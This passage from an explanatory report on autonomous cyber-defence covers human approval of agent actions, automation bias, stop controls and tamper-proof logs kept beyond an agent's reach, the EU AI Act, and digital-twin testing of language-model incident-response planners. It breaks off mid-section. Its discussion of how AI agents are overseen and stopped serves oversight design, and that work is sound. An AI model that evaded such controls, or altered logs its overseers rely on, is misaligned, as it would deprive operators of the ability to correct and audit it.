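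Approval also takes staff. For example, 300 approvals a day at 10 minutes each take 50 hours. If each analyst can spend six hours of a shift on reviews, a company needs nine analysts every day for this task alone.

Even that assumes requests arrive only when an analyst is free. Suppose they arrive at random around the clock, averaging 12.5 an hour, and review times vary widely around the ten-minute average. With three analysts always on duty, a request waits about five minutes on average before anyone opens it. A fourth analyst reduces the wait to about one minute, but the review still takes ten minutes on average. Keeping four analysts on duty around the clock requires 672 hours of work a week, or about 19 full-time staff at 35 hours each.

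Attacks also produce approval requests in bursts. If an outbreak reaches 50 laptops, four analysts each reviewing one laptop at a time need just over two hours. Approving the isolations as a batch is much faster, but the analysts then judge whether there is an outbreak, not whether each laptop is infected.

The company could shorten each review to one minute, which would reduce the daily work to five hours, but a minute is rarely long enough to check the software's summary as well as read it. Requiring fewer approvals would work better. If the software handles the laptops by itself and only 20 actions a day need a person's approval, full ten-minute reviews take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

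### Whether the reviewer notices a mistake

An approval step prevents a misfire only if the reviewer rejects the action. People tend to accept automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. The best-known experiments on this bias come from medicine and aviation, so they are indirect evidence about security analysts.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast X-rays with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. After ten examples with correct suggestions, the radiologists rated 40 more images, 12 of which had a wrong suggestion. The least experienced group chose the correct category for about 80% of images when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they misjudged most of the images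 that had wrong suggestions.

Computer advice can improve decisions overall even when it is sometimes wrong. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2014), in *Automation bias*, gave 26 British general practitioners 20 hypothetical prescribing cases. The doctors chose a prescription, saw computer advice that was right about 70% of the time, and could then change their choice. After seeing the advice, they corrected a wrong decision in 13.1% of cases and changed a right decision to a wrong one in 5.2%, a net improvement of about 8 percentage points.

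The doctors in that study had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. An analyst at 02:16 usually sees the software's conclusion first, along with evidence the software selected. That seems likely to increase the bias, although these experiments don't establish it. For the few actions where there is time, the company could show the analyst the raw logs first and then the recommendation.

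People who supervise software without approving its actions may stop looking for anything it hasn't flagged. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a highly reliable but imperfect computer aid. When it failed to warn them of an event, they were more likely to miss the event than students with no aid. In a security team, this would mean that people miss more of the attacks the software misses.

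In the threshold formula for an imperfect reviewer, *b* is the share of false alarms that the reviewer approves. If the reviewer approves everything, *b* is 1 and the threshold falls to zero. Acting at once would then always be better, because the review delays correct actions and prevents no wrong ones. The company can estimate *b* by adding known false alarms to the queue, with the command disconnected so that approving them has no effect. If a reviewer approves 12 of 20 such tests, the estimate of *b* is 0.6, but 20 tests give only a rough figure. Reviewers who learn to recognise the tests will also make *b* look lower than it is.

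Reviewers can also trust the software too little. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues) lists a lack of trust between operators and AI agents among the main obstacles to responsible use. A reviewer who refuses too many justified actions leaves attackers on the network, so the company should test for this too.

### Explanations for the reviewer

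Reviewers can correct the software more easily if they can see why it acted. ARCD funded a five-month study by BMT and Mind Foundry of how to explain the decisions of defensive agents trained through reinforcement learning. The researchers built a demonstrator that showed incident responders and managers how an attack had developed, what the agents did and which features of the situation influenced each decision.

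Frazer-Nash reports that participants could use the context to work out why the agents had acted, but struggled with negative scores, which mark features that counted against an action. They responded better to explanations that matched their own idea of what should matter. This is encouraging but also risky, because a familiar explanation can make a wrong decision look right. The explanations mattered most when participants disagreed with the agents. The newsletter doesn't include the number of participants or how often an explanation led them to reject a bad action.

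In a separate ARCD project, Cambridge Consultants used a second neural network to describe an agent's behaviour in ordinary words, such as that the agent is changing access rules on one machine because very high traffic on a particular link suggests an attack that floods the network. Adding these descriptions did not make the agent perform worse. However, this kind of explanation covers only the evidence for an attack. To approve disabling the backup account, the analyst also needs to know that order processing will stop, and that information has to come from the record of dependencies.

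### Trials with military users

ARCD also tested how people might work with agents that have different levels of autonomy. Tulpa, a company that studies how people and machines work together, interviewed more than ten military stakeholders and built a console for managing defensive agents in simulated attacks. Military users could set an agent's policy, monitor its performance, correct it during an attack and review its actions afterwards. The trials therefore covered most of the overseer's work, including the preparation and review that a test of approval alone would have missed.

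In late 2024 Frazer-Nash, which led this part of the programme, described the work as ongoing and said it would produce a roadmap to "full auto" cyber defence. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) says that military users had by then evaluated the prototypes, to explore how different autonomy modes can build trust and encourage adoption. The article gives no participant numbers, error rates or comparison between modes, so it is evidence that the trials happened, but not that any mode leads to better decisions. Trust alone would also be a poor measure of success, since the radiologists' mistakes came from following a system too readily.

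In *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, Blakely, Billings and colleagues tested more directly whether an agent helps people, by assessing what a prototype contributed to cyber operators' work at a 2022 exercise in Estonia. The six teams' objectives included monitoring a simulated power network and stopping the other teams from achieving theirs. With so few teams, one unusually skilled team could change the result, so the experiment can reveal problems with an agent but can't measure its effect precisely.

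### Stopping the software and reviewing its actions

In its 2023 report with the Alan Turing Institute, for which the researchers interviewed 23 experts, CSET asks for three properties that make oversight possible without approval of every step:

- Directability means that operators can redirect the system or shut it down.
- Observability means that they get enough data for an accurate, current picture of the situation and of how well the system is performing.
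- Auditability means that the system records its decisions and the reasons for them, even when it works too fast for people to follow.

Directability does little for a single action, such as disabling an account, which the identity system does in about a second, before anyone can object. Stopping the software helps when it repeats a mistake. If a faulty rule isolates 20 laptops a minute and an analyst takes six minutes to notice and press stop, 120 laptops are isolated. The policy's hourly cap would limit that to ten and give the analyst nearly an hour to find the fault. The cap slows the software enough for people to supervise it and stop it in time.

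Stopping the software partway through an action can itself do harm. If the analyst stops it after it has changed the backup account's password in the identity system but before it has given the new one to the order program, orders fail. The company therefore needs one control that prevents new actions but lets the current one finish or roll back, and another that cuts the software off immediately, for cases such as an attacker taking control of it.

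CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the NCSC recommends an emergency shutdown for AI agents. Shutting down response software removes a defence, which an attacker would welcome. The company should therefore have someone ready to take over the software's work before shutting it down.

Reviewing automated actions afterwards can shorten an outage, though it comes too late to prevent the first mistake. If the software wrongly isolates a salesperson's laptop at 9:00, the salesperson loses half an hour of work with a review at 9:30, but the whole day with a review the next morning. An organisation can therefore review reversible actions in order of how much harm each hour of delay does. If nobody uses a blocked address, its review can wait until the end of the week.

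The reviewer needs a record that the agent can't alter. The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends keeping agents in areas of the network where they cannot write to the logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. In complete logs, though, long chains of reasoning and repetitive data can hide the few lines that explain a decision. A reviewer would be able to answer most of their first questions from a short record of the evidence, the command, its target and the result.

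### Does a person have to decide?

One side of the debate regards human approval at machine speed as a formality and wants people to govern the policy instead. *Human in the loop*, from the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), calls human approval vital but warns that it may not scale, because operators can respond only so fast. CSET likewise argues that autonomous defence loses its speed advantage if it has to wait for approval at every step. It adds that even human defenders rarely have full freedom to act without approval.

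Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, apply the argument to power grids. They describe a "governance latency gap", which exists when safe operation requires action before people can judge or authorise it. In their hypothetical example, a system may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent failures from spreading. They conclude that people should exercise their authority in advance, by limiting what the software may do, defining when it must call a person and requiring records that others can audit. They also want operators and governments to coordinate across borders, because isolating one part of a grid may affect a neighbouring country.

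Others argue that somebody has to answer for a consequential action, so a person must decide on it. Yazdinejad and colleagues themselves acknowledge that if an automated isolation contributes to a power cut, responsibility may be spread across the system's designers, vendors, operators and owners, and investigators may find that nobody made a decision at the time. An organisation could use this to avoid blame altogether.

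The May 2026 guidance supports the second side on high-impact actions. In it, agencies from the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance advise organisations to prevent AI agents from taking such actions without prior human approval. They also want a person to review or approve actions where mistakes could do serious harm, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. For moderate stakes, they suggest requiring several agents to agree on an action, and for high stakes they want a person's approval as well. Agreement among agents is less reliable if they use the same model or evidence, since they may make the same mistake.

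The guidance mainly covers language-model agents in every kind of work, and some of its advice suits cyber defence poorly. It recommends that organisations make agents stop and ask a person when the agents are uncertain. A purchasing agent can usually do that safely, but if response software stops to ask at 02:14, the attacker keeps encrypting files. For the file-server company, a safer default is to take a small reversible action, such as isolating the sales computer, and then ask a person to decide on anything larger.

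Officials expect to delegate more to agents in future. In July 2026 the NCSC, which had co-written the May guidance, set out a vision of defensive agents that detect and contain breaches at machine speed, according to Futurescot. In the United States, General Eubank of Army Cyber Command told reporters that the Army had to decide how much risk to accept from agents. Breaking Defense (2026) takes this to mean that a severe and fast-moving threat might require agents to make high-stakes decisions that only people make today. Eubank also said that none of the 19 things he had listed to change was a product.

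The two sides are closer than they appear. In the power-grid scenario, the software may isolate parts of the computer network, but it needs human authorisation to change the protective relays or operate physical switches. The May guidance leaves room for agents to handle low-risk tasks without a person approving each one. The two sides still disagree about actions that are both urgent and consequential, such as shutting down a payment server that is losing $1 million a minute.

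Approval provides real accountability only if the person approving has grounds to refuse. An analyst with 20 seconds and only the software's own summary has almost none. Making that analyst formally responsible would create what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A manager who has studied the costs and signed the policy can better answer for the result.

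Approval is still useful for some consequential actions, because policies cover only the situations their authors foresaw and many large decisions can wait ten minutes. Once the software has isolated the sales computer, the analyst has time to consider whether to shut down the file server. People can still make the wrong decision, as Cloudflare's employee did when disabling the wrong service, but requiring approval gives someone with wider knowledge a chance to object.

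For urgent cases, a person could also authorise a class of actions for a limited time. CSET suggests that autonomy might vary with the threat, much as the US military's readiness changes with its DEFCON level. During a confirmed outbreak, the manager on duty might let the software disconnect servers in one office for the next two hours. The manager would judge the overall risk, which is possible in a few minutes, and the software would choose which servers to disconnect. The authority should expire automatically, because people recovering from an attack may forget to withdraw it.

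### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, but recitals only guide the interpretation of a law and are not binding.

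A tool that only detects and contains cyber attacks would therefore probably fall outside this class, even at a power company. The case for excluding a product that also controls pumps or balances electricity supply would be weaker, because its purpose is not solely cybersecurity. A tool that isolates laptops at an ordinary company would usually fall outside the class anyway, since it does not help run any of the listed infrastructure.

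Security software can still be high-risk for other reasons. The Act also lists systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, which could include a tool that scores employees as possible insider threats. Safety components in products such as machinery and medical devices can also qualify as high-risk under a separate rule. The classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, so a company should check each function of a product that has several.

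Where Article 14 of the Act applies, it doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that match its risk, autonomy and context. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop control. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Software that acts first and reports afterwards could meet these requirements if people can intervene in practice.

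These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as infrastructure and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

Another EU law, the NIS2 directive of 2022, already requires member states to ensure that the management bodies of many important organisations approve their cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Member states must also ensure that those bodies can be held liable for breaches of the rules. This fits the argument for governing policy in advance, because managers cannot avoid the duty by leaving individual decisions to software.

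It is less clear who pays when an automated response causes damage. CSET notes that it could be uncertain who is at fault if an agent misses an attack, overreacts to an imagined one or falls for a trick that would fool no human. Security vendors and human defenders already raise similar questions, and CSET saw no need for immediate regulation in 2023. The file-server company can use its contracts to reduce the uncertainty by separating the vendor's responsibility for a faulty detection rule from its own responsibility for letting that rule disable the backup account.

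## How is a response plan tested in a replica before it runs?

An analyst who has to approve a response often can't tell whether its commands will work. Response software can test them first on a digital twin, a replica of the network. Two systems published in August 2026 do this. Gao and colleagues built one for a test network of five servers, and *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* describes the other, for a network of about 33 components, such as servers and routers.

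### Why test a plan first?

The software detects an attack only through alerts and logs, which it can misinterpret. Gao and colleagues trained a fairly small language model to identify an attacker's tactics from such records. It identified 98% of the cases in which an attacker gained a first foothold, and 84% of its reports of this tactic were correct. For privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains more rights on a machine, it identified 58% of the cases, and only 38% of its reports were correct. A response plan based on a false report may block a route that the attacker never used.

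The repair itself may also fail. In a separate test, the model proposed the next action for 150 recorded incidents, and a coding agent with the correct answers judged whether each proposal would advance the recovery as far as the correct answer would. The agent approved 128 proposals, or 85%. Recovering one machine typically takes six actions, so if each had an independent 85% chance of working, all six would work less than 40% of the time. The agent did not run the proposals, so the test leaves out errors such as mistyped file names.

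Software can try its commands on an isolated twin and correct mistakes there instead of on the live network. If a command stops the wrong service on the twin, the only loss is the time needed to reset it, whereas on the live network everyone would lose that service.

### From a dependency model to a running copy

The idea of checking a response before using it is much older than these systems. In 2002, most automatic response systems used a fixed table that matched each type of intrusion to a response. Toth and Kruegel objected that a countermeasure such as a new firewall rule can also harm legitimate users, sometimes more than the attack would. They proposed a model of the network and an algorithm that estimates how each possible response would affect the network's parts. The software could then choose the response that meets the security requirements with the least harm to legitimate users.

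At the file-server company, such a model would show that disabling the backup account stops orders. The calculation is quick, but it can't reveal a dependency that nobody entered or a command that doesn't work. A replica copied from the machines can reveal both if it includes the programs involved.

Researchers later used abstract models to plan whole sequences of responses. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* argues that these methods need an accurate simulator, which defenders rarely have.

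One way to improve a simulator is to fit it to measurements from a working replica. *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026), a research platform, does this with data from a replica called a digital twin, then trains response strategies in the simulation. In four security tasks, this narrowed the gap between how the strategies performed in simulation and in practice. The 33-component test network is adapted from one in this platform.

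### Planning with a hidden state

Both August systems treat recovery as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing a series of actions without seeing the true situation. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action.

As in the six-stage model of recovery, the true state *s*ₜ is hidden and each action *a*ₜ has a cost, which is mainly the time it takes. For a whole network, the state also records which machines the attacker has compromised, and an action also specifies which machine to work on next. Two more parts complete the model:

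- The belief *b*ₜ(*s*) = P(*s*ₜ = *s* | *o*₀, …, *o*ₜ) is the probability of each possible state, given the observations *o* up to step *t*, such as alerts, logs and whether services respond.
- The transition probability P_θ(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) describes how an action changes the state. It depends on θ, the attack that took place.

The planner looks for the policy, a rule for choosing an action from the current belief, that has the lowest expected total cost.

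Suppose the file-server company's software has ended the attacker's session and believes there is a 70% chance that the attacker has no other way in. Ten minutes pass without a suspicious login. If such a quiet spell has a 95% chance of occurring when the attacker is out and a 40% chance when the attacker is still in, Bayes' theorem raises the belief to

0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 85%.

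The August systems estimate the belief more crudely. They ask a language model to predict the state several times and count the answers, so if the model predicts eight times out of ten that the attacker is gone, the belief is 80%. This measures how consistent the model is, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will appear certain. In one of the five-server tests, the attacker compromised three servers and only probed the other two. The model was rightly confident that the first three were compromised, but gave each of the other two only a 58% chance of being safe.

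A full belief would need a probability for every possible state, which is infeasible because seven yes-or-no entries for each of 33 components give 2²³¹ states. The planners instead treat components as independent and store one probability for each of the 231 entries. This ignores the links that a spreading attack creates between machines. For example, if the attacker is thought to have reached the file server from the sales computer, learning that the sales computer is clean should make the file server less likely to be compromised, but a planner that assumes independence can't draw that conclusion.

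### Inferring the attack and replaying it

Before planning, the software has to estimate θ. The five-server system asks its language model for ten separate assessments of the attack and keeps the techniques that appear in more than half of them. It then repeatedly tries those techniques on the twin, along every link between machines. If a stolen password opens the file server from the sales computer in nine out of ten attempts, the software gives that step a probability of 90%. The result is an attack graph, a map of the machines and the likely steps between them.

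The 33-component system infers which steps the attacker took and what each one targeted, then replays the whole sequence on the twin. It compares the result with the real incident, including the affected machines, the attacker's privileges, the state of services and the alerts. For example, the model might infer that the attacker guessed the file server's password. If the replay sets off hundreds of failed-login alerts but the real logs contain none, the software sends this mismatch back to the model, which might then infer that the password was stolen.

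The system allows one such correction. In tests with a moderately skilled attacker, the share of predictions that included a particular privilege-escalation flaw rose from 15% to 65% after the correction. In the "novice" attack, the share that included password guessing against a file-transfer service rose from 25% to 55%. In the "expert" attack, every prediction already included every step before the correction.

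A replay that matches the logs is good evidence for the inferred attack but doesn't prove it, because different attacks can leave the same traces. An attacker who copied the contracts before encrypting them might set off the same alerts as one who only encrypted them.

### Choosing which machine to repair first

Five servers can be repaired in 120 different orders, and 33 components in about 9 × 10³⁶, so the planners compare only a few. The 33-component system starts by ranking the machines by their probability of being compromised. After each repair, it compares only the possible orders of the top three remaining machines, of which there are at most six. It draws possible network states from the belief, simulates each order on them and picks the one with the lowest average cost.

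The five-server system also simulates the attack spreading during repairs. It may therefore start by repairing a machine that connects two compromised parts of the network, because this makes further spread less likely.

The larger system leaves out this spread and assumes that all other machines stay as they are during a repair. It also drops the smaller system's importance weights and counts every minute of waiting equally, whichever compromised machine is waiting. Under that rule, it is best to start with the machine that is quickest to repair. If the sales computer takes 10 minutes and the file server 60, starting with the sales computer makes the server wait 10 minutes, while the reverse order makes the sales computer wait an hour. The rule is reasonable if containment has stopped the attacker and the machines matter equally. At this company the file server matters far more, so the importance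 weights would improve the plan.

### Trying out the commands

Once the 33-component system has picked a machine, it chooses each repair action as follows:

1. A language model proposes two candidate actions.
2. For each candidate, the model writes two possible continuations, or rollouts, that carry the recovery through to the end.
3. Another language model turns every action in the rollouts into commands that make the repair and commands that verify it.
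4. The software checks that the files, services and network paths in the commands exist on the twin. It then runs the commands there and checks whether they complete the intended stage.
5. The cost of an action is the time its commands took. If any check fails, the cost is infinite.
6. Before each rollout, the software restores the twin to the same checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. Otherwise the later trials would run on a network that earlier ones had already repaired.
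7. The software chooses the candidate with the lowest average cost, restores the checkpoint again and runs the chosen commands on the twin. The result updates the belief, and the cycle repeats.

With *M* rollouts, the estimated cost of candidate *a* is

*Q*(*b*ₜ, *a*) = (1/*M*) Σᵣ Σ *c*_twin(*â*),

where the inner sum covers every action *â* in rollout *r*, and *c*_twin is the measured time or infinity.

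At the file-server company, suppose the software has already isolated the sales computer and restricted the backup account. It now has to make the stolen password useless, and the model proposes two ways of doing so:

| Candidate | Time for this action | Time for the rest, in two rollouts | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the password and give the new one to both programs | 50 s | 310 s and 270 s | 340 s |
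| Give each program its own account, then disable the old one | 90 s | 240 s and 210 s | 315 s |

Replacing the password is quicker, but the company would still have to separate the two programs' accounts later to prevent a repeat. The software therefore chooses to separate the accounts, which saves 25 seconds overall. A planner that looked only one step ahead would have chosen to replace the password.

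Suppose that one rollout for the separate accounts ends with a command to restore files from a folder that doesn't exist. The average for that candidate becomes infinite, and the software replaces the password instead, even though the faulty command had nothing to do with accounts. With six actions in each of two rollouts, twelve sets of commands have to work. If each set has an independent 95% chance of working, a candidate passes only 54% of the time, and both candidates fail 21% of the time. When both fail, the system commits no action and counts the planning attempt as a failure.

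The rule is also slow. If each of the six stages takes one action, the first decision requires trying 24 sets of commands, the next 20, and so on, for a total of 84 trials for one machine.

A trial can miss a failure if its verification is poor. The same language model writes both the repair commands and the commands that check them, so one error can affect both. In the running example, disabling the account left the attacker's session open. If the model failed to account for this, its verification commands might check only that the account was disabled, and the action would pass.

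### Results on five servers and 33 components

Gao and colleagues tested their system against three attacks, which compromised three, four and all five servers respectively. The attackers used weak passwords, an open file share and known software flaws. In 50 runs of each attack, the system fully recovered the network about 90% of the time. General-purpose language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so less than 75% of the time.

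The comparison with an earlier planner is better evidence of the twin's value. The planner in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* also looks ahead, but it uses a language model to predict the results of its actions instead of running them on a twin. It and another specialised system recovered the network in only 50% to 65% of runs. Gao and colleagues attribute their higher recovery rate to trial runs on the twin, which is a plausible explanation.

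The 33-component system did about as well on a harder network. The table compares it with whichever general model succeeded most often in each scenario:

| Attack | System | Successful recoveries | Planning | Running the commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Twin-tested | 90% | 79.8 min | 43.5 s |
| Novice | GPT-5.5 | 72% | 28.5 min | 66.7 s |
| Experienced | Twin-tested | 88% | 102.9 min | 137.9 s |
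| Experienced | Claude Opus 4.8 | 67% | 73.9 min | 151.6 s |
| Expert | Twin-tested | 86% | 106.7 min | 144.4 s |
| Expert | Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 80.4 min | 145.0 s |

The advantage over the best general model is 18 to 26 percentage points. The paper's headline range of 18 to 31 points also includes comparisons with weaker general models. The system improves reliability, not speed. In the novice attack, it ran its plan 23 seconds faster but took 51 minutes longer to prepare it. Likewise, the 15.1% time saving that Gao and colleagues report for the five-server system counts only the time spent running commands, not planning or trials on the twin.

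A general model could use the time it saves to try again after a failure. If attempts are independent and failed ones take as long as successful ones, GPT-5.5 would need an average of 41 minutes to recover from the novice attack, compared with 89 for the twin-tested system. In the expert attack, the twin-tested system would be slightly faster, at 127 minutes compared with about 135 for GPT-5.5. Repeated attempts may not be independent, though, because a model that makes an error about a server is likely to repeat it.

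All these success rates were measured in the replica. In the 33-component tests, a recovery counted as successful if it completed all six stages and its commands passed their checks on the replica. The system had therefore already tried its commands on the same machines that were used to score it. A success rate of 90% shows that the system can usually find a plan that works on the replica, but not how often the plan would work on a live network that differs from it.

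### How did recovery succeed when the attack inference was so poor?

In the novice scenario, the model's 20 predictions found only half of the attacker's actions, yet the system recovered the network 90% of the time. The average was also 50% before the replay corrected the inference. It was 60% afterwards, which still left many actions undetected.

One likely reason is that a defender can repair a machine without knowing exactly how the attacker got in. Three of the five actions in the novice attack tried the username as the password, each against a different login service. Replacing the weak passwords would fix all three, even if the model had named only one. The inference measure also ignored which machine each action targeted, so the model could name the wrong technique and still send the planner to the right machine. The planner also reads the alerts itself, so it doesn't depend entirely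 on the inferred attack.

Some of the successes may have been incomplete. The planning model counts a machine that was never compromised as already recovered, so if the inference missed a compromised machine, the plan might leave it alone and still reach what the software counts as full recovery. The published definition of success doesn't rule this out. A test could give the planner a correct description of the attack in some runs and a deliberately wrong one in others. If the success rate hardly changed, either the inference adds little or the scoring misses the damage caused by wrong inferences.

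Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own system has this problem, since a wrong guess about the attacker's tactics makes the attack graph inaccurate and the choice of machines worse.

### Planning without a twin

*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, published by Gao, Hammar and Li in February 2026, describes a planner that uses a language model instead of a twin to predict the results of actions. The model proposes three actions, predicts the recovery state and alerts that would follow each, and simulates three ways the recovery could continue. The planner picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery. When the real alerts differ from the predicted ones, another model, GPT-5.2, revises the guess about the attacker's tactics.

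This takes less work, since nobody has to build a replica. The planner took about 20 minutes to produce a five-action plan on one graphics processor, and its predictions of the recovery state exactly matched the correct answer 98% of the time. But those answers came from a dataset of incident descriptions, not from running commands. Under the model's instructions, a completed stage also can never become incomplete again, so in the predicted recovery a second stolen account can't send the company back to containment.

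The reported 23% faster recovery is measured in abstract units of time, not minutes. Each action counted as one unit, a superfluous action added one more, and a plan that never reached recovery counted as 20. GPT-5.2 judged which actions were effective. The planner and the general models had similar failure rates, so the evidence suggests that the planner's plans were shorter but not more reliable.

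*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* presents the forerunner of this planner and proves that, under certain assumptions, more planning time can make the chance of choosing a hallucinated action as small as desired. The method compares several proposals and selects the one with the shortest predicted recovery. This helps when mistakes are occasional and bad proposals look worse than good ones, but much less when the model is consistently wrong about a particular server. A trial on a good replica can expose that kind of mistake.

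### Which responses can wait for a test?

The attacker at the file-server company would encrypt another 160,000 files during 80 minutes of planning, so the software can't wait that long before isolating the sales computer.

Testing is worthwhile if it prevents more damage than the delay causes. Let *r* be the chance that an untested plan contains a fault the test would catch, *G* the cost of that fault on the live network, *d* the damage per minute of waiting and *T* the length of the test in minutes. The company should test if

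*rG* > *dT*.

Suppose there is a 25% chance that replacing the backup account's password would stop orders, at a cost of $8,000. The test is then worth $2,000, the expected loss it would avoid. While the encryption is running, waiting 80 minutes for the test costs $160,000. Once the software has isolated the sales computer and restricted the account, the same wait might cost $10 a minute, or $800, so testing is the better choice.

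So the software should contain the attack first and use the time gained to test the rest of the plan. It should also copy the sales computer's memory before testing, because the evidence in it may disappear. Removing the attacker's access can wait if containment holds. Patching, separating the accounts and restoring the files can usually wait too, because an extra hour or two matters little in a recovery that takes days.

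The company can still test containment commands in advance. On a quiet weekday, it could run on the twin the commands that isolate an office computer or restrict an account, and keep the versions that work. At 02:14, the software would use a tested command without delay. The company would have to repeat the tests after relevant changes to the network.

Running several copies of the twin at once could also shorten the wait. The 33-component system tests four rollouts for each decision, so four copies could run them in parallel. Gao and colleagues suggest this kind of testing as a partial remedy for the burden of failed trials. At best, it could cut the time for the four rollouts to about a quarter, and the company would have to pay for four copies.

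### Smaller replicas

A replica needs memory and processing power for every machine it contains, so leaving machines out makes it possible to run more replicas on the same hardware. *SCyTAG* (Tayouri, Duani and colleagues, 2025) describes software that builds a replica containing only what a particular attack needs. The software is designed to assess threats before an attack, but the same reduction could let response tests use less memory and processing power.

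The software turns a description of the network into a list of logical facts, such as which program runs on which machine and which connections the firewall allows. It extracts the attacker's techniques from a threat report and combines them with these facts to produce an attack graph. It then uses virtual machines and containers to build a replica with only the machines on the attack's path and the switches and routers needed to connect them. An automated attack tool then carries out the attack in the replica.

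| Network | Full size | Reduced size | Attack on full network | Attack on reduced network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real company office | 54 nodes | 10 nodes | 736 s | 456 s |
| Invented bank | 95 nodes | 12 nodes | 337 s | 252 s |
| Enlarged bank | 1,471 nodes | 12 nodes | Couldn't run | Same replica as the bank |

For the office and the bank, every attack step that worked on the full replica also worked on the reduced one. The full replica of the enlarged bank took about 2 hours and 7 minutes to start its devices, used nearly all of the test computer's 16 gigabytes of memory and then crashed. That computer could handle at most 575 nodes. A larger computer could handle more, but few companies would want to pay for a complete copy of a big network for each test.

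Tayouri and colleagues enlarged the bank by adding departments but kept the attack the same, so it needed the same machines as before. The reduction from 1,471 nodes to 12 is therefore less remarkable than it looks, since an attack that spread through many departments would need a larger replica.

A replica that can replay an attack may also be inadequate for testing a response, because when several routes lead to the same result, the software keeps one at random. A response that blocks that route would succeed on the replica even if the others remained open on the real network. Tayouri and colleagues recommend skipping this selection when defenders want a full list of the gaps in their defences, and it makes sense to skip it when testing responses too.

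The reduction can also remove systems that a response might harm. At the file-server company, the attacker goes from the sales computer to the file server and never touches the order-processing server. A replica of the attack path would therefore leave that server out, and disabling the backup account would appear to break nothing. To test the response, the company would have to add the order-processing server, the backup store, and anything else that depends on the machines and accounts the plan changes. The replica would then be larger, but still much smaller than a copy of the whole network.

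## Does replaying the attack show that a defence works and breaks nothing?

A trial on a replica can confirm that a response's commands run without showing that they stop the attacker. For example, a firewall rule may install correctly on a route that the attacker never uses. Replaying the attack with the defence in place is a more direct test. It gives good evidence about that particular attack, but it reveals broken services only if the testers check them, and in published tests they check very few.

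### The paired test

The test runs the same attack with and without the defence:

1. Save the state of the replica, run the attack and record which steps succeed.
2. Restore the saved state and apply the defence.
3. Run the attack again and compare its progress.
4. Check that legitimate services still work.

At the file-server company, the attack might have four steps: log in with the stolen password, find the contracts, encrypt them and leave a ransom note. On the unchanged replica, all four succeed. If the company then restricts the backup account to the two computers that normally use it, the login from the sales computer fails and the later steps fail with it. The share of successful steps falls from 100% to zero.

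*Automated Repeatable Adversary Threat Emulation with Effects Language (EL)* (2025) treats restoring the environment after an attack as an important part of adversary emulation. Without this step, a second run would have no readable contracts left to encrypt, and a useless defence could appear to have protected them.

Because the attack is the same both times, any difference in its progress comes from the defence. If the attacker chose a new route for each run, the testers couldn't tell whether the defence or the route had caused the difference. The laboratory test of Microsoft Defender had this problem, because its automated attacker did not always take the same route.

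A scripted attack also can't adapt to the defence. If the company removes one file-copying program, the script fails when it calls that program, but a human attacker would probably use another. A defence that passes the test therefore closes one route but might not stop the same criminals.

Testers can partly make up for this by scripting attacks that try another procedure when one fails, as *Automated Repeatable Adversary Threat Emulation with Effects Language (EL)* describes. The company could use the fixed attack to measure the defence, then run a version with alternatives to see how easily an attacker could get around it. The second test would still cover only the alternatives that somebody thought of.

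### COHORT

Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026), in *COHORT*, automated the whole procedure, including the invention of the defences. Their scripted attacker already controls one computer, has a valid password for another and knows where to find sensitive files. Five language-model agents share the defender's work:

- The suggester reads the record of the attack and proposes a defence.
- The implementer turns the proposal into at most 20 device commands.
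- The critic reviews the commands and can send them back, for up to five rounds in total.
- The judge replays the attack and compares the results.
- The summariser writes a report for people to read.

All the agents use the same model, GPT-5.4 mini. They work on an emulated network with real FortiGate firewall software, Cisco router software and the software switch Open vSwitch, so they write commands that real devices accept. The computers on the network run Linux. MITRE's attack tool, Caldera, carries out the attacks with real commands.

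The researchers built three networks. The small one has one firewall and one switch, and the medium one has two segments behind a central firewall. The large one imitates a company campus with five core routers and four floors, each with its own router, firewall and main switch. On each network they ran four attacks: stealing files, encrypting files for ransom, sending data out hidden in requests for website addresses, and guessing a password to reach a second computer.

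They compared the full system with a single agent that suggested, implemented and checked defences by itself, and with a version whose implementer never acted on the critic's advice. The three versions made 1,782 attempts at a defence in total. An attempt succeeded if it reduced the share of successful attack steps and two connectivity checks still passed. The last two columns below show the average cost and time of an attempt, each divided by the success rate.

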